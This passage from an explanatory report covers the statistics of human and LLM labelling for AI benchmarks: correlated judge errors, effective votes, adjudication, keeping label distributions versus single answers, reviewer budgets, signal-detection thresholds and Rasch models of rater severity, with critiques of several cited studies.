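Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. With *T* = 2, odds of 64 to 1 become 8 to 1. It worked well for Dawid-Skene and GLAD, but choosing *T* requires items with known answers. It also doesn't change which label is most probable, so it can reduce the confidence in a wrong label but can't correct it.

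The study covers tasks such as recognising images and judging sentiment, which usually have a reference answer. On a contested question, such as which of two good answers is better, it isn't clear what an 80 percent chance of being "correct" would mean. For such questions, developers may do better to keep the whole distribution of labels.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

If reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items, each extra vote adds less information. A formula from survey research converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

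effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if reviewers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives 5/2 = 2.5 effective votes, and adding more reviewers could never raise this above 1/0.25 = 4. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example of 1,000 reviewers in groups of 200 uses the same formula.

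The formula comes from the variance of an average. It is exact when reviewers' scores count equally and their errors have the same variance. For a majority vote on yes-or-no labels, it is only a guide, because the result also depends on how often three or more reviewers err together. It doesn't apply directly to weighted votes.

The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every reviewer adds an extra point to every answer, the correlation doesn't change, because the extra point never varies.

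*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to language models. Nine LLM judges from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

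The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of the items, barely above its best member's 71.8 percent. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7 percent, below simple majority vote, and on a second dataset it gained less than a point.

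Some of these errors may be cases where the models' choices matched those of a human minority, since Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided people. But this can't explain the whole result, because the same nine judges had only 1.99 effective votes on a benchmark of answer pairs where one choice was definitely correct.

There is much less evidence about people. Kohli estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human panels, based on drawing ten labels per item from the pooled answers of the 100 people. Because this method doesn't follow individual reviewers, it removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The crowd's majority also served as the answer key, so any error that most people shared counted as correct. Both choices probably make people look more independent than they are.

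The human datasets in Wullschleger and colleagues' study allow another rough estimate, because experts confirmed the answers separately.

| Task | Labels per item | Average reviewer | Actual majority | Three independent reviewers | All labels independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 83.6% | 89.3% | 92.8% | About 99% |
| Is a film review positive? | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% | 86.7% | About 92% |

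The last two columns are calculated from the average reviewer's accuracy. On the first task, ten people did worse than three independent reviewers would have done. On the second, five or six people did about as well as three to five independent reviewers would have. The comparison is imprecise because the averages count every reviewer equally, although some people labelled far more items than others. If the busiest reviewers were the least accurate, that would explain part of the shortfall. Still, the results suggest that people's errors can also be strongly correlated, and that the strength of the correlation varies between tasks.

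### Adjudication

Many projects settle disputed items by adjudication rather than by a formula. The reviewers discuss the item until they agree, or a senior reviewer decides. In the price-statistics system that Beskorovainyi describes, for example, an expert makes the decision if the weighted vote is tied, a reviewer abstains, or someone suggests a different category.

Suppose two independent reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time. They agree on the right label for 64 percent of items, agree on the wrong one for 4 percent, and disagree on the other 32 percent. If a senior reviewer settles the disagreements with 90 percent accuracy, 92.8 percent of the final labels are correct (64 + 28.8). If the senior reviewer is as accurate as the other two, 89.6 percent are correct, the same as with a majority vote of three.

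Adjudication doesn't correct the 4 percent of items that both reviewers got wrong, because the reviewers agreed on them. This problem is much bigger when the reviewers share a misleading preference. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right, they agree on the wrong label for 36 percent of items, so even a senior reviewer who never made a mistake could raise the accuracy to only 64 percent.

Final labels also hide how much the reviewers disagreed. An item that two people argued about for an hour looks the same in the published data as one that both passed immediately. If one senior reviewer settles every dispute, that person's preferences decide all the contested items, which make up nearly a third of the dataset in the example above. A strict senior reviewer would make the whole benchmark stricter, and the final labels would contain no disagreement that could reveal this.

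Discussion can help when one reviewer has noticed something the other missed, such as an error in a cited source. But reviewers may also agree only because one defers to the other, as often happened in the DeepFact pilot. Agreement measured after a discussion is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the original judgments were.

Developers can limit these problems with little extra work. They can save each reviewer's label before any discussion, and ask the senior reviewer for a verdict before showing them the other labels. They can also send a random sample of undisputed items to adjudication. If the senior reviewer rejects many of those labels, the problem extends beyond the disputed items.

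### Why no rule can find an error that everyone shares

Suppose every reviewer prefers the longer answer in every pair. The longer answers may be better, or the reviewers may simply like length. The labels are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the labels must give the same result in both and be wrong in one.

Wullschleger and colleagues describe a mathematical version of this problem. In the simpler testing models, reversing every true label and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probability of the observed labels unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether the reviewers are good or reliably wrong. Starting from the majority vote steers the algorithm towards the first explanation. This is reasonable when most labels are right, but the algorithm is then relying on an assumption about the reviewers that it hasn't learned from the data.

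An error that affects only some items is harder to notice, because the reviewers do well on the rest. Suppose five reviewers label 100 items. Four of them mislabel the same 20 because of a shared misconception, and the fifth gets all 100 right. Majority vote chooses the wrong label for those 20 items. Dawid-Skene then estimates that the four are perfect and that the fifth is right only 80 percent of the time, so it gives the least weight to the best reviewer. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be unfair in this way to reviewers with valid minority views.

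More votes from reviewers who share the misconception would reinforce the wrong estimate. Enough known-answer items covering the misconception would show that the fifth reviewer's apparent 20 percent error rate was really the error rate of the other four.

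## Should disagreement be kept, and how many reviewers does each item need?

Voting, Dawid-Skene and adjudication usually produce one label per item. Some researchers would rather keep every reviewer's label, because on many tasks the spread of opinion is part of what an evaluation should measure. Others hold that a benchmark needs a single answer and that disagreement is mostly error. Measuring the spread also costs more, because it takes more reviewers per item than choosing a single label.

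### The case for a single answer

Many questions have a right answer regardless of how people vote. Suppose ten reviewers work out 17 × 24, and eight get 408 while two get 398. Scoring a model on how closely it matches this split would treat the wrong answers as a perspective and reward the model for copying mistakes, since it would do best by answering 398 a fifth of the time.

Even when opinions legitimately differ, someone often has to make a decision. A filter must either show a comment or hide it. A company with a written policy wants to know whether its model follows that policy, and a reviewer's disagreement with the policy is not evidence either way. Better criteria can also remove a lot of disagreement, as the near-unanimous factual checks in MKA suggest.

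Developers who take this view usually hold a vote or have the reviewers discuss the item. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a third option, excluding items that divide reviewers. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but limits the benchmark to the easier cases.

### The case for keeping the spread

Lora Aroyo, Chris Welty, Barbara Plank, and Valerio Basile and colleagues have argued that disagreement can carry information. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study of labelling budgets, cites Plank and Basile among the researchers who want benchmark makers to publish each reviewer's label.

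The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when a label depends on the reader. *Maximizing Signal* gives the example of a classifier that separates opinions about religion from factual statements. "Easter is a Christian holiday" is clearly factual. But people will disagree about a remark that pities some men and ends with "Bless them!", and their answers will probably vary with their background. A single label would hide that the remark sounds religious to some readers and not to others.

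Stricter rules can make reviewers agree on such tasks without making their labels useful. *Maximizing Signal* retells the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Their detailed scheme achieved high agreement, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

The paper divides tasks into three kinds. Some concern observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, so disagreement means someone made a mistake. Others have a workable definition but leave some cases ambiguous, such as what a blurred photograph shows. The third kind depends on reviewers' own beliefs, as in identifying sexist language, and here the paper recommends keeping the disagreement. But it rejects the view that every response is equally valid, because people misclick and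 misread on subjective tasks too.

This division is sensible, but many AI evaluations contain more than one kind of task. A chatbot's medical answer may include a dose that is right or wrong and a tone that patients will receive differently, so developers should decide whether to keep disagreement separately for each criterion. The decision also depends on the purpose of the labels. A company checking its own policy on offensive language may need one label per item, whereas a company predicting how the public will react needs the spread of labels. Storing the individual labels allows for both uses, because developers can calculate a majority later, but if they store only the majority, the individual labels are lost.

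### What a single label discards

Suppose 100 people judge two comments. The first gets 51 votes for "toxic" and 49 against, and the second gets 95 and 5. Majority vote labels both "toxic". Two models that each get one comment wrong then receive the same score:

| | 51/49 comment | 95/5 comment | Accuracy | Individual labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Not toxic | Toxic | 50% | 144 of 200 |
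| Model B | Toxic | Not toxic | 50% | 56 of 200 |

Model A sided with nearly half of the reviewers on a close call. Model B contradicted almost everyone on a clear one.

The majority label for the close call could also easily change with new reviewers. If five new people from the same population judged each comment, a majority would call the 51/49 comment toxic about 52 percent of the time and the 95/5 comment toxic 99.9 percent of the time.

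Bonagiri and colleagues argue that rankings based on majority vote can never be perfectly stable if one item's label is decided by a single vote. The argument also requires two systems with scores so close that changing one label could reorder them. Their method gives an item partial credit when its label is uncertain. It assumes that each item has one true quality level, so a credit of 0.55 expresses doubt about that level. By contrast, a 55 to 45 split in labels describes people's opinions, and that description could be perfectly accurate.

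### Scoring a model against a distribution

To score a model this way, an evaluator needs the model's own distribution. This can come from the probabilities that the model assigns to each label or from asking it the same question many times. A simple measure of the difference is total variation:

distance = the sum, over all labels, of |model's share − reviewers' share|

Suppose 60 percent of reviewers call a reply safe, 30 percent call it unclear and 10 percent call it unsafe. Two models give these distributions:

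- Model A gives 50, 30 and 20 percent. Its distance is 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.20.
- Model B gives 100 percent to "safe". Its distance is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80.

Both models favour "safe", so they have the same accuracy against the majority label. Pandita and colleagues use this sum, which runs from 0 to 2. Many textbooks halve it. The halved values here, 0.10 and 0.40, are the shares of each model's answers that would have to change to match the reviewers.

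Another common measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises a model heavily for ruling out a label that people use. In its usual form, it would be infinite for Model B, which assigns zero probability to labels that 40 percent of reviewers chose.

These measures can mislead when each item has few reviewers. Suppose 60 percent of the population would call each comment in a large collection toxic. One model assigns "toxic" a probability of 60 percent for every comment, and an overconfident model always assigns 100 percent. The table shows each model's expected distance from the reviewers' labels.

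| Reviewers per item | Model with the correct 60/40 split | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

With one reviewer per item, the overconfident model gets the better score. A single label always looks like a 100-to-0 split, which is closer to that model's answer. Adding items would not fix this, because these figures are already averages over all possible samples of reviewers.

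### When more than one label is defensible

The distribution of labels from even a large panel can be misleading if the form allows only one answer. A reviewer may have to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic" while thinking that both are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They compare the usual forced choice with "response sets", in which reviewers mark every label they consider reasonable.

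Suppose 100 people judge a reply. Thirty accept only "toxic", thirty accept only "not toxic", and forty would accept either. If the forty choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one label, 30 people label the reply toxic. If they choose "toxic", 70 do, although nobody's opinion of the reply is different.

Groups with different views can also produce the same split. A 30-to-70 split can come from these reviewers or from a group in which 70 people firmly reject "toxic". Response sets distinguish the two, since 70 percent of these reviewers accept "toxic" but only 30 percent of the other group do. A platform that hides a reply when at least half of reviewers consider "toxic" defensible would hide it only in the first case.

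This matters when developers choose an LLM judge by its agreement with people. The judge and people may accept the same labels as defensible but tend to pick different ones when limited to one. Forced choice would then make the judge look worse than it is.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes the procedure:

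1. Ask each judge to rate every item ten times with a forced choice and ten times with response sets.
2. Rank the judges by various measures of agreement with people. Some use forced choices, such as exact matches, Cohen's kappa and KL divergence. Another compares the share of people who accept each label with the judge's equivalent share.
3. Take the top judge under each measure and see how well it does two jobs, which are deciding what to filter and estimating how common a property is.

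The judges handled indeterminate items very differently. If a judge called a summary "not fluent" when forced to choose one label, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" was between about 10 and 53 percent, depending on the judge.

Judges selected using forced-choice measures did as much as 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets. In one comparison shown in Guerdan's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. On the fluency task in the earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries people would call fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. This example is somewhat unfair to forced choice because it uses KL divergence in the direction that the researchers found less reliable.

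A larger weakness is that the human response sets are simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a range of values, taken from the language models, for how often people would also have accepted the label they rejected. When people rarely accept both labels, the better form of KL divergence does almost as well as response sets. Response sets do substantially better only when more than about 20 to 30 percent of people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and the researchers could not establish how common that is.

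The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers define success at both tasks by what people would accept. That definition suits a platform that wants to hide anything a reasonable person might call toxic, but it works less well for a developer who wants to predict which of two answers users will pick.

Still, the suggested remedies take little extra work. Developers can add an option such as "maybe", defined as "both answers are reasonable", so they don't have to guess how reviewers who were torn made their choice. If they already have forced-choice labels, they can collect ratings both with and without this option on a small sample. In the simulations, about 100 paired ratings recovered most of the benefit. That figure depends on the assumption that torn reviewers lean the same way on every item in a task, so developers may need more ratings with real data.

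### More items or more reviewers?

With a budget of 1,000 labels, a developer could ask one reviewer about each of 1,000 items or ten reviewers about each of 100. For an average, such as the share of answers that pass, spreading the labels over more items is nearly always better:

squared standard error = variance between items / *N* + variance within items / (*N* × *K*)

Here *N* is the number of items and *K* the number of reviewers per item. The second term depends only on the total number of labels, so if that total is fixed, spreading the labels over more or fewer items changes only the first term. With the variances calculated earlier for HealthBench, about 0.07 between cases and 0.11 within them, one physician on each of 1,000 cases gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Ten physicians on each of 100 cases give 2.8 points.

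The formula doesn't cover distances between distributions, which a single label per item can't measure properly. Pandita and colleagues, who work at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied both situations with a simulator:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, to describe how reviewers' labels tend to split.
2. Draw a split for each simulated item, such as 70 to 30, and draw *K* human labels from it.
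3. Draw *K* answers for model A from the same split, so that model A behaves like another group of the same people.
4. Draw *K* answers for model B from a split that mixes in some random noise.
5. Score both models against the human labels, and check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce if the models were equally good.

They used five sets of labels. One covers the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments, one is the DICES safety data, and one, D3code, has ratings of offensiveness from people in 21 countries. The other two come from different questions about the same 2,000 job-related tweets. The simulated budgets ran from 100 to 50,000 labels in total, with 1 to 500 reviewers per item.

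The table shows the smallest budget that was enough to reliably detect that model B was worse when noise made up 30 percent of its split. The number of reviewers shown is the one that gave the clearest result at that budget, so smaller panels may sometimes be enough. The number of items is calculated from the budget and the number of reviewers.

| Data | Majority accuracy: labels | Reviewers per item | Total variation: labels | Reviewers per item | Items |
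|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | About 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | About 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | About 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | About 6 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

Having many items with one or two reviewers each worked best for matching the majority, except on the last question. Matching the distribution took far more reviewers per item, but no dataset needed more than 1,000 labels to do it. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five reviewers per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

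One reviewer per item works for measuring accuracy because random errors average out over many items. Averaging doesn't make any individual label reliable, though, and the errors lower the scores of both models in a comparison. Using one reviewer per item is therefore better suited to comparing models than to creating an answer key.

The figures in the last column are the most surprising, and developers should not copy them. A benchmark of eight comments works in the simulator because model B's fault affects every item. A real model might handle ordinary insults well and fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect, and eight comments would probably miss that. The figures for the two jobs datasets are even more extreme because the fitted parameters imply that nearly every simulated tweet in question 3 has almost the same split, with 27 to 28 percent of reviewers choosing the most common label.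 When items are nearly identical, a benchmark with one item works about as well as a benchmark with many. Real tweets surely vary more, but five labels per tweet are too few to estimate accurately how much more.

Whether large panels are best also depends on the statistical test. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation instead of the clearest difference, the best panels on these datasets had one to eight reviewers.

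In a further simulation based on the toxicity data, the way 2,500 labels were divided changed the share of runs in which model A, which is better by design, received the better score.

| Reviewers per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

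Accuracy falls as the panels grow. Each model gives as many answers as there are reviewers, and only its most common answer counts. With many answers, the noise in model B rarely changes its most common answer, so the two models often tie.

For total variation, one reviewer per item did as well as 250, and intermediate numbers did worst. But with one label and one answer per item, total variation only counts mismatches. This worked here because model B differed from model A only by added noise. An overconfident model that always gave the majority answer would match individual labels more often than model A, so it would score better.

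The finding that about 1,000 labels can suffice applies to fairly large differences between models. As a rough rule, detecting a difference a third as large takes about nine times as much data. The researchers have not tested their recommendations on newly collected labels because, they say, doing so would exceed their budget. A developer who has 1,000 labels and wants to measure the spread of opinion is probably safer with 20 reviewers on each of 50 varied items than with 120 reviewers on each of eight.

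### Reviewers from the same pool

Adding reviewers from the same pool does not remove a preference that is common in that pool. Suppose 70 percent of a labelling company's workers prefer the longer of two equally good answers, while the product's users are evenly divided. Collecting labels from more of these workers only brings the estimate closer to 70 percent, which is 20 points above the figure for users.

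The simulator can't show this problem. It draws the human labels and model A's answers from the same split, so the best possible model is one that perfectly copies the pool's taste. Keeping the whole distribution of labels doesn't help either, since it describes only the people who supplied them.

Recruiting from several populations can help if the developer records who gave each label and weights the groups to match the intended users. With 500 workers from the original company and 500 from an evenly divided pool, the simple average would still be 60 percent. But the developer could at least see from the gap between the two groups that the result depends on who was asked, which they could not learn by adding another 1,000 workers from the original company.

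## How do strict, lenient and cautious reviewers shift the labels?

Two reviewers can notice the same problems in an AI answer and still label it differently, because one of them needs less evidence before rejecting it. These differences average out across a mixed panel, but not when one person labels every answer or when the whole panel leans the same way. To correct for them, developers have to distinguish between how well a reviewer tells bad answers from good ones and how readily that reviewer rejects answers.

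### Skill and decision threshold

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions based on uncertain evidence, makes this distinction. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. Bad items look worse on average, but some acceptable items look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer flags an item when this impression exceeds a decision threshold.

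A reviewer's skill is the distance between their average impressions of bad and sound items. Psychologists measure it in standard deviations and call it d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 2, a reviewer with a neutral threshold, halfway between the two averages, catches 84 percent of bad items and wrongly flags 16 percent of sound ones. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold half a standard deviation in either direction, in a batch where 10 percent of items are bad.

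| Threshold | Bad items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Share of batch flagged | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 69% | 7% | 13% | 91% |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 23% | 84% |
| Cautious | 93% | 31% | 37% | 72% |

The flag rate rises from 23 to 37 percent between the neutral and the cautious reviewer, although both are equally skilled. The standard formula, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, confirms this:

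d′ = z(share of bad items caught) − z(share of sound items flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 84 percent becomes 1 and 31 percent becomes −0.5. The neutral reviewer's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the cautious reviewer's is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

Accuracy is a poor measure of skill here. The lenient reviewer has the most correct labels only because 90 percent of the items are sound. If half were bad, the lenient and cautious reviewers would each be right 81 percent of the time. DeepFact's known-answer claims were mostly unsupported, so accuracy on them favored suspicious reviewers.

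Developers can calculate d′ only from items already known to be bad or sound, and they need enough of each. For example, a reviewer who flagged none of 20 sound items would have an infinite d′. The formula also assumes that reviewers' impressions of bad and sound items follow bell curves of equal width, which may be wrong if the bad items range from small slips to dangerous advice.

### Why caution can be rational

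The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain how to find it: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and choose the threshold with the highest total. If correct labels cost nothing, this means flagging an item whenever

chance that it is bad > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

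A reviewer who receives equal blame for both mistakes should flag items that are more likely to be bad than sound. If a miss brings nine times as much blame, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being bad. These are the best thresholds for the same batch, again with a d′ of 2:

| Blame for a miss, compared with a false alarm | Flag if the chance of a bad item exceeds | Bad items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Share of batch flagged |
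|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 46% | 2% | 6% |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 84% | 16% | 23% |
| 24 times as much | 4% | 93% | 31% | 37% |

The "neutral" threshold is neutral only in that it lies halfway between the two averages. Because so few items are bad, it suits a reviewer for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Safety reviewers may well be in that position. If a harmful answer reaches users, someone may trace it back to the reviewer who approved it, but few people re-examine the harmless answers that reviewers reject. Caution then protects the reviewer, while the developer has to deal with the false alarms.

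The amount of blame doesn't fully determine a reviewer's threshold. Lynn and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not easily adapt their thresholds to the payoffs, and they suggest that people in the same experiment may choose different thresholds because their attitudes to risk differ. Two reviewers with the same contract and instructions could therefore differ considerably in how cautious they are.

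Developers can penalise reviewers for both kinds of mistake on hidden test items, so that reviewers' incentives better match the harm each mistake does. They can also ask reviewers how likely an item is to be bad and apply one threshold to all the answers. Developers then choose the threshold explicitly, but this only helps if different reviewers mean roughly the same thing by "20 percent".

### The many-facet Rasch model

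When reviewers give scores instead of flags, strictness appears as severity, a stable tendency to give lower scores than other reviewers would give to the same work. Exam boards have the same problem with essay markers. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989 and which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A "facet" is anything that systematically affects the score. In plain words, the formula in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* is:

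ln(chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − step difficulty

- **Quality** is how good the answer is.
- **Criterion difficulty** is how hard it is to score well on this criterion. For example, accuracy may be harder to achieve than fluency.
- **Severity** is how strict the reviewer is. It is positive for a severe reviewer and negative for a lenient one.
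- **Step difficulty** is how hard it is to move up from one particular score to the next.

Suppose two reviewers score an answer from 1 to 4. The answer's quality is 1, the criterion difficulty is 0, and the three steps have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. For a severe reviewer with a severity of 1, the log-odds of giving a 3 rather than a 2 are 1 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For a lenient reviewer with a severity of −1, the log-odds are 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2, so a 3 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a 2. On average, the severe reviewer gives the answer 2.5 and the lenient one gives it 3.7.

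Subtracting 1.2 points from all of the lenient reviewer's scores would be a poor correction because the gap between the reviewers depends on the answer's quality. If the quality were 4 instead of 1, both reviewers would usually give the answer full marks, and their averages would be 3.9 and 4.0. The model allows for this because severity changes the odds of each step rather than shifting every score by a fixed number of points.

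Software estimates all of these quantities together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. This only works if reviewers grade some of the same answers. If one group of reviewers grades one set of answers and a separate group grades another, low scores in the first set could mean strict reviewers or poor answers, and there is no way to tell which from the scores.

The basic Rasch model also has no term for skill. Basic GLAD has the opposite limitation, since it estimates each reviewer's skill but not their severity.

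Its assumption that a reviewer is equally severe with everything is also doubtful. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that standard versions hold severity constant across the people being graded and throughout the grading sequence. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied nine language models that answered ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. In 30 of the 90 combinations of language model and question, severity differed significantly from that language model's overall level. The language models called comments "hate speech" more readily than expected, but they were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of four language models. A single severity figure is therefore an average that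 may combine strictness on some questions with leniency on others.

### Do adjusted scores change which system wins?

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used the model to reanalyse ratings from an OpenAI project on summarising text. Fifteen trained reviewers had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI systems, human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. The paper describes the dataset as 639 summaries in one place and 639 articles in another.

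Agreement was modest on the 371 summaries with at least two reviewers, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since many reviewers gave a 7 very often. This probably explains part of it, because reviewers gave identical accuracy scores 68.5 percent of the time, but 22.6 percent of the pairs of accuracy scores were more than one point apart.

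The researchers estimated each reviewer's severity and their centrality, which is a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. A reviewer who gives only scores of 3, 4 and 5 makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. The researchers measured centrality by estimating separate step difficulties for each reviewer and calculating how widely these were spread.

Their description of this measure contradicts itself. It links centrality, the tendency to avoid extreme scores, to closely spaced steps in one sentence and to widely spaced steps a few lines later. The later statement is right, as a three-point scale shows. When quality, severity and criterion difficulty cancel out, a reviewer whose steps are at −2 and 2 gives the middle score 79 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a reviewer whose steps are at −0.5 and 0.5. The results use the correct reading and identify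 one person, Reviewer 10, as both fairly severe and unusually central.

The adjustment changed the systems' ranking. By average rating, the best AI system was T5, a model trained on example summaries, followed by another model of that type and then one that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two human-feedback models ranked above every other system and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent the systems, because some had lenient reviewers and others had harsh ones. They note that Reviewer 10 was among those who graded the top human-feedback model.

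This conclusion would mean that the wrong systems had been winning, but it may not hold. The researchers fitted a separate model for each source of summaries, and separate fits do not automatically share a scale. Adding 1 to every severity and every quality in a fit leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so the software needs a convention to fix the zero point. A common one is to set the average severity to 0.

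Suppose two systems both have a true quality of 1, but the first system's reviewers have severities of 1 and 2, while the second's have severities of −1 and 0. If each system's fit sets its own average severity to 0, the estimated qualities are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The two equal systems appear two units apart because the adjustment removes none of the difference in average severity between the two groups of reviewers. If each fit instead set the average quality to 0, all systems would tie.

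Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not report which convention they used or describe any step that links the fits. They tried a joint model with an extra term for the system but could not estimate it. They warn that the raw averages and the adjusted scores are on different scales. The same caution applies to comparing adjusted scores across systems.

The separate fits would be roughly comparable if the same reviewers had graded every system in the same proportions. The paper suggests this was largely the case, because most reviewers graded all 19 summaries of each article they saw. But then a severe reviewer would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, so severity could hardly have changed the raw ranking and there was little to correct. If the systems had different reviewers, the separate fits could not reliably correct for differences in severity.

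Something other than reviewer severity probably changed the ranking of at least some systems. The best human-feedback model rose from third to second among the AI systems even when the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model with no reviewer terms. The change in scale may explain this, since a Rasch-type model stretches differences near the top of the scale, where most of these ratings lie. The researchers fairly describe their results as a proof of concept. The results show how to find reviewers such as Reviewer 10, but they are weak evidence that human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

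A better design would fit one model to all the summaries and then average the estimated qualities by system. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted human ratings of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems in this way. They used a separate fit for 17 LLM judges, but compared the two fits mainly through correlations, which don't depend on where either scale has its zero. The correlation between the human and LLM estimates of quality was 0.37, and a rank correlation between three expert reviewers and the seven larger LLM judges was 0.69.

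### Severity in safety and health labels

Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the Rasch model to part of the DICES safety data in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (2025). They randomly chose five of the 123 reviewers and 100 of the 350 conversations, and analysed the answers to six questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, scored as 0 for "no", 1 for "unsure" and 2 for "yes".

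The reviewers' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66, a spread of 2.49 units. The most lenient reviewer's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were therefore e²·⁴⁹, or about 12, times the most severe reviewer's. If the most severe reviewer had a 20 percent chance of choosing the higher answer for a given conversation, the most lenient would have a 75 percent chance.

The word "severe" is misleading here because a high score means more harm. The most "severe" reviewer gave scores near zero, reporting the least harm, and most people would call that lenient towards the chatbot. On Sachdeva and Boudol's scale, too, a severe rater is one who seldom calls a comment hateful. Anyone who uses a severity estimate has to check whether a high score is good or bad.

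The analysis has other weaknesses:

- Five people are too few to show how much severity varies among reviewers in general.
- The 123 reviewers include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for low-quality work. A random draw of five has about a 57 percent chance of including at least one of them. Someone who clicked "no" throughout would look just like the most severe reviewer.
- The six questions did not measure one underlying quality. A reviewer may be quick to see bias and slow to see misinformation, and one severity figure would hide this.

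Niu and colleagues found that each reviewer was consistent by the usual statistical standards, so they suggest that the differences may reflect legitimate views of harm rather than errors. That may be right, but a reviewer who has misunderstood a question can be just as consistent.

In HealthBench, by contrast, the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in the labels. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in how often physicians pass an answer. The lower figure makes sense because the physicians had similar training and judged each answer against a written criterion. The DICES reviewers came from the general public and answered broad questions about safety.

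The two results are closer than they look, because one is a share of variance and the other is the distance between the extremes of a group. If the pass rates of HealthBench's 186 physicians followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected gap between the strictest and the most lenient would be about 33 points.

### Engineers and AI agents auditing the same benchmark

A 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of AI coding ability, shows how hard it is to interpret a difference in flag rates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as possibly broken. A task might have tests that reject correct solutions, for example, or instructions that leave out something the tests require. Two separate reviews then examined the 286 tasks:

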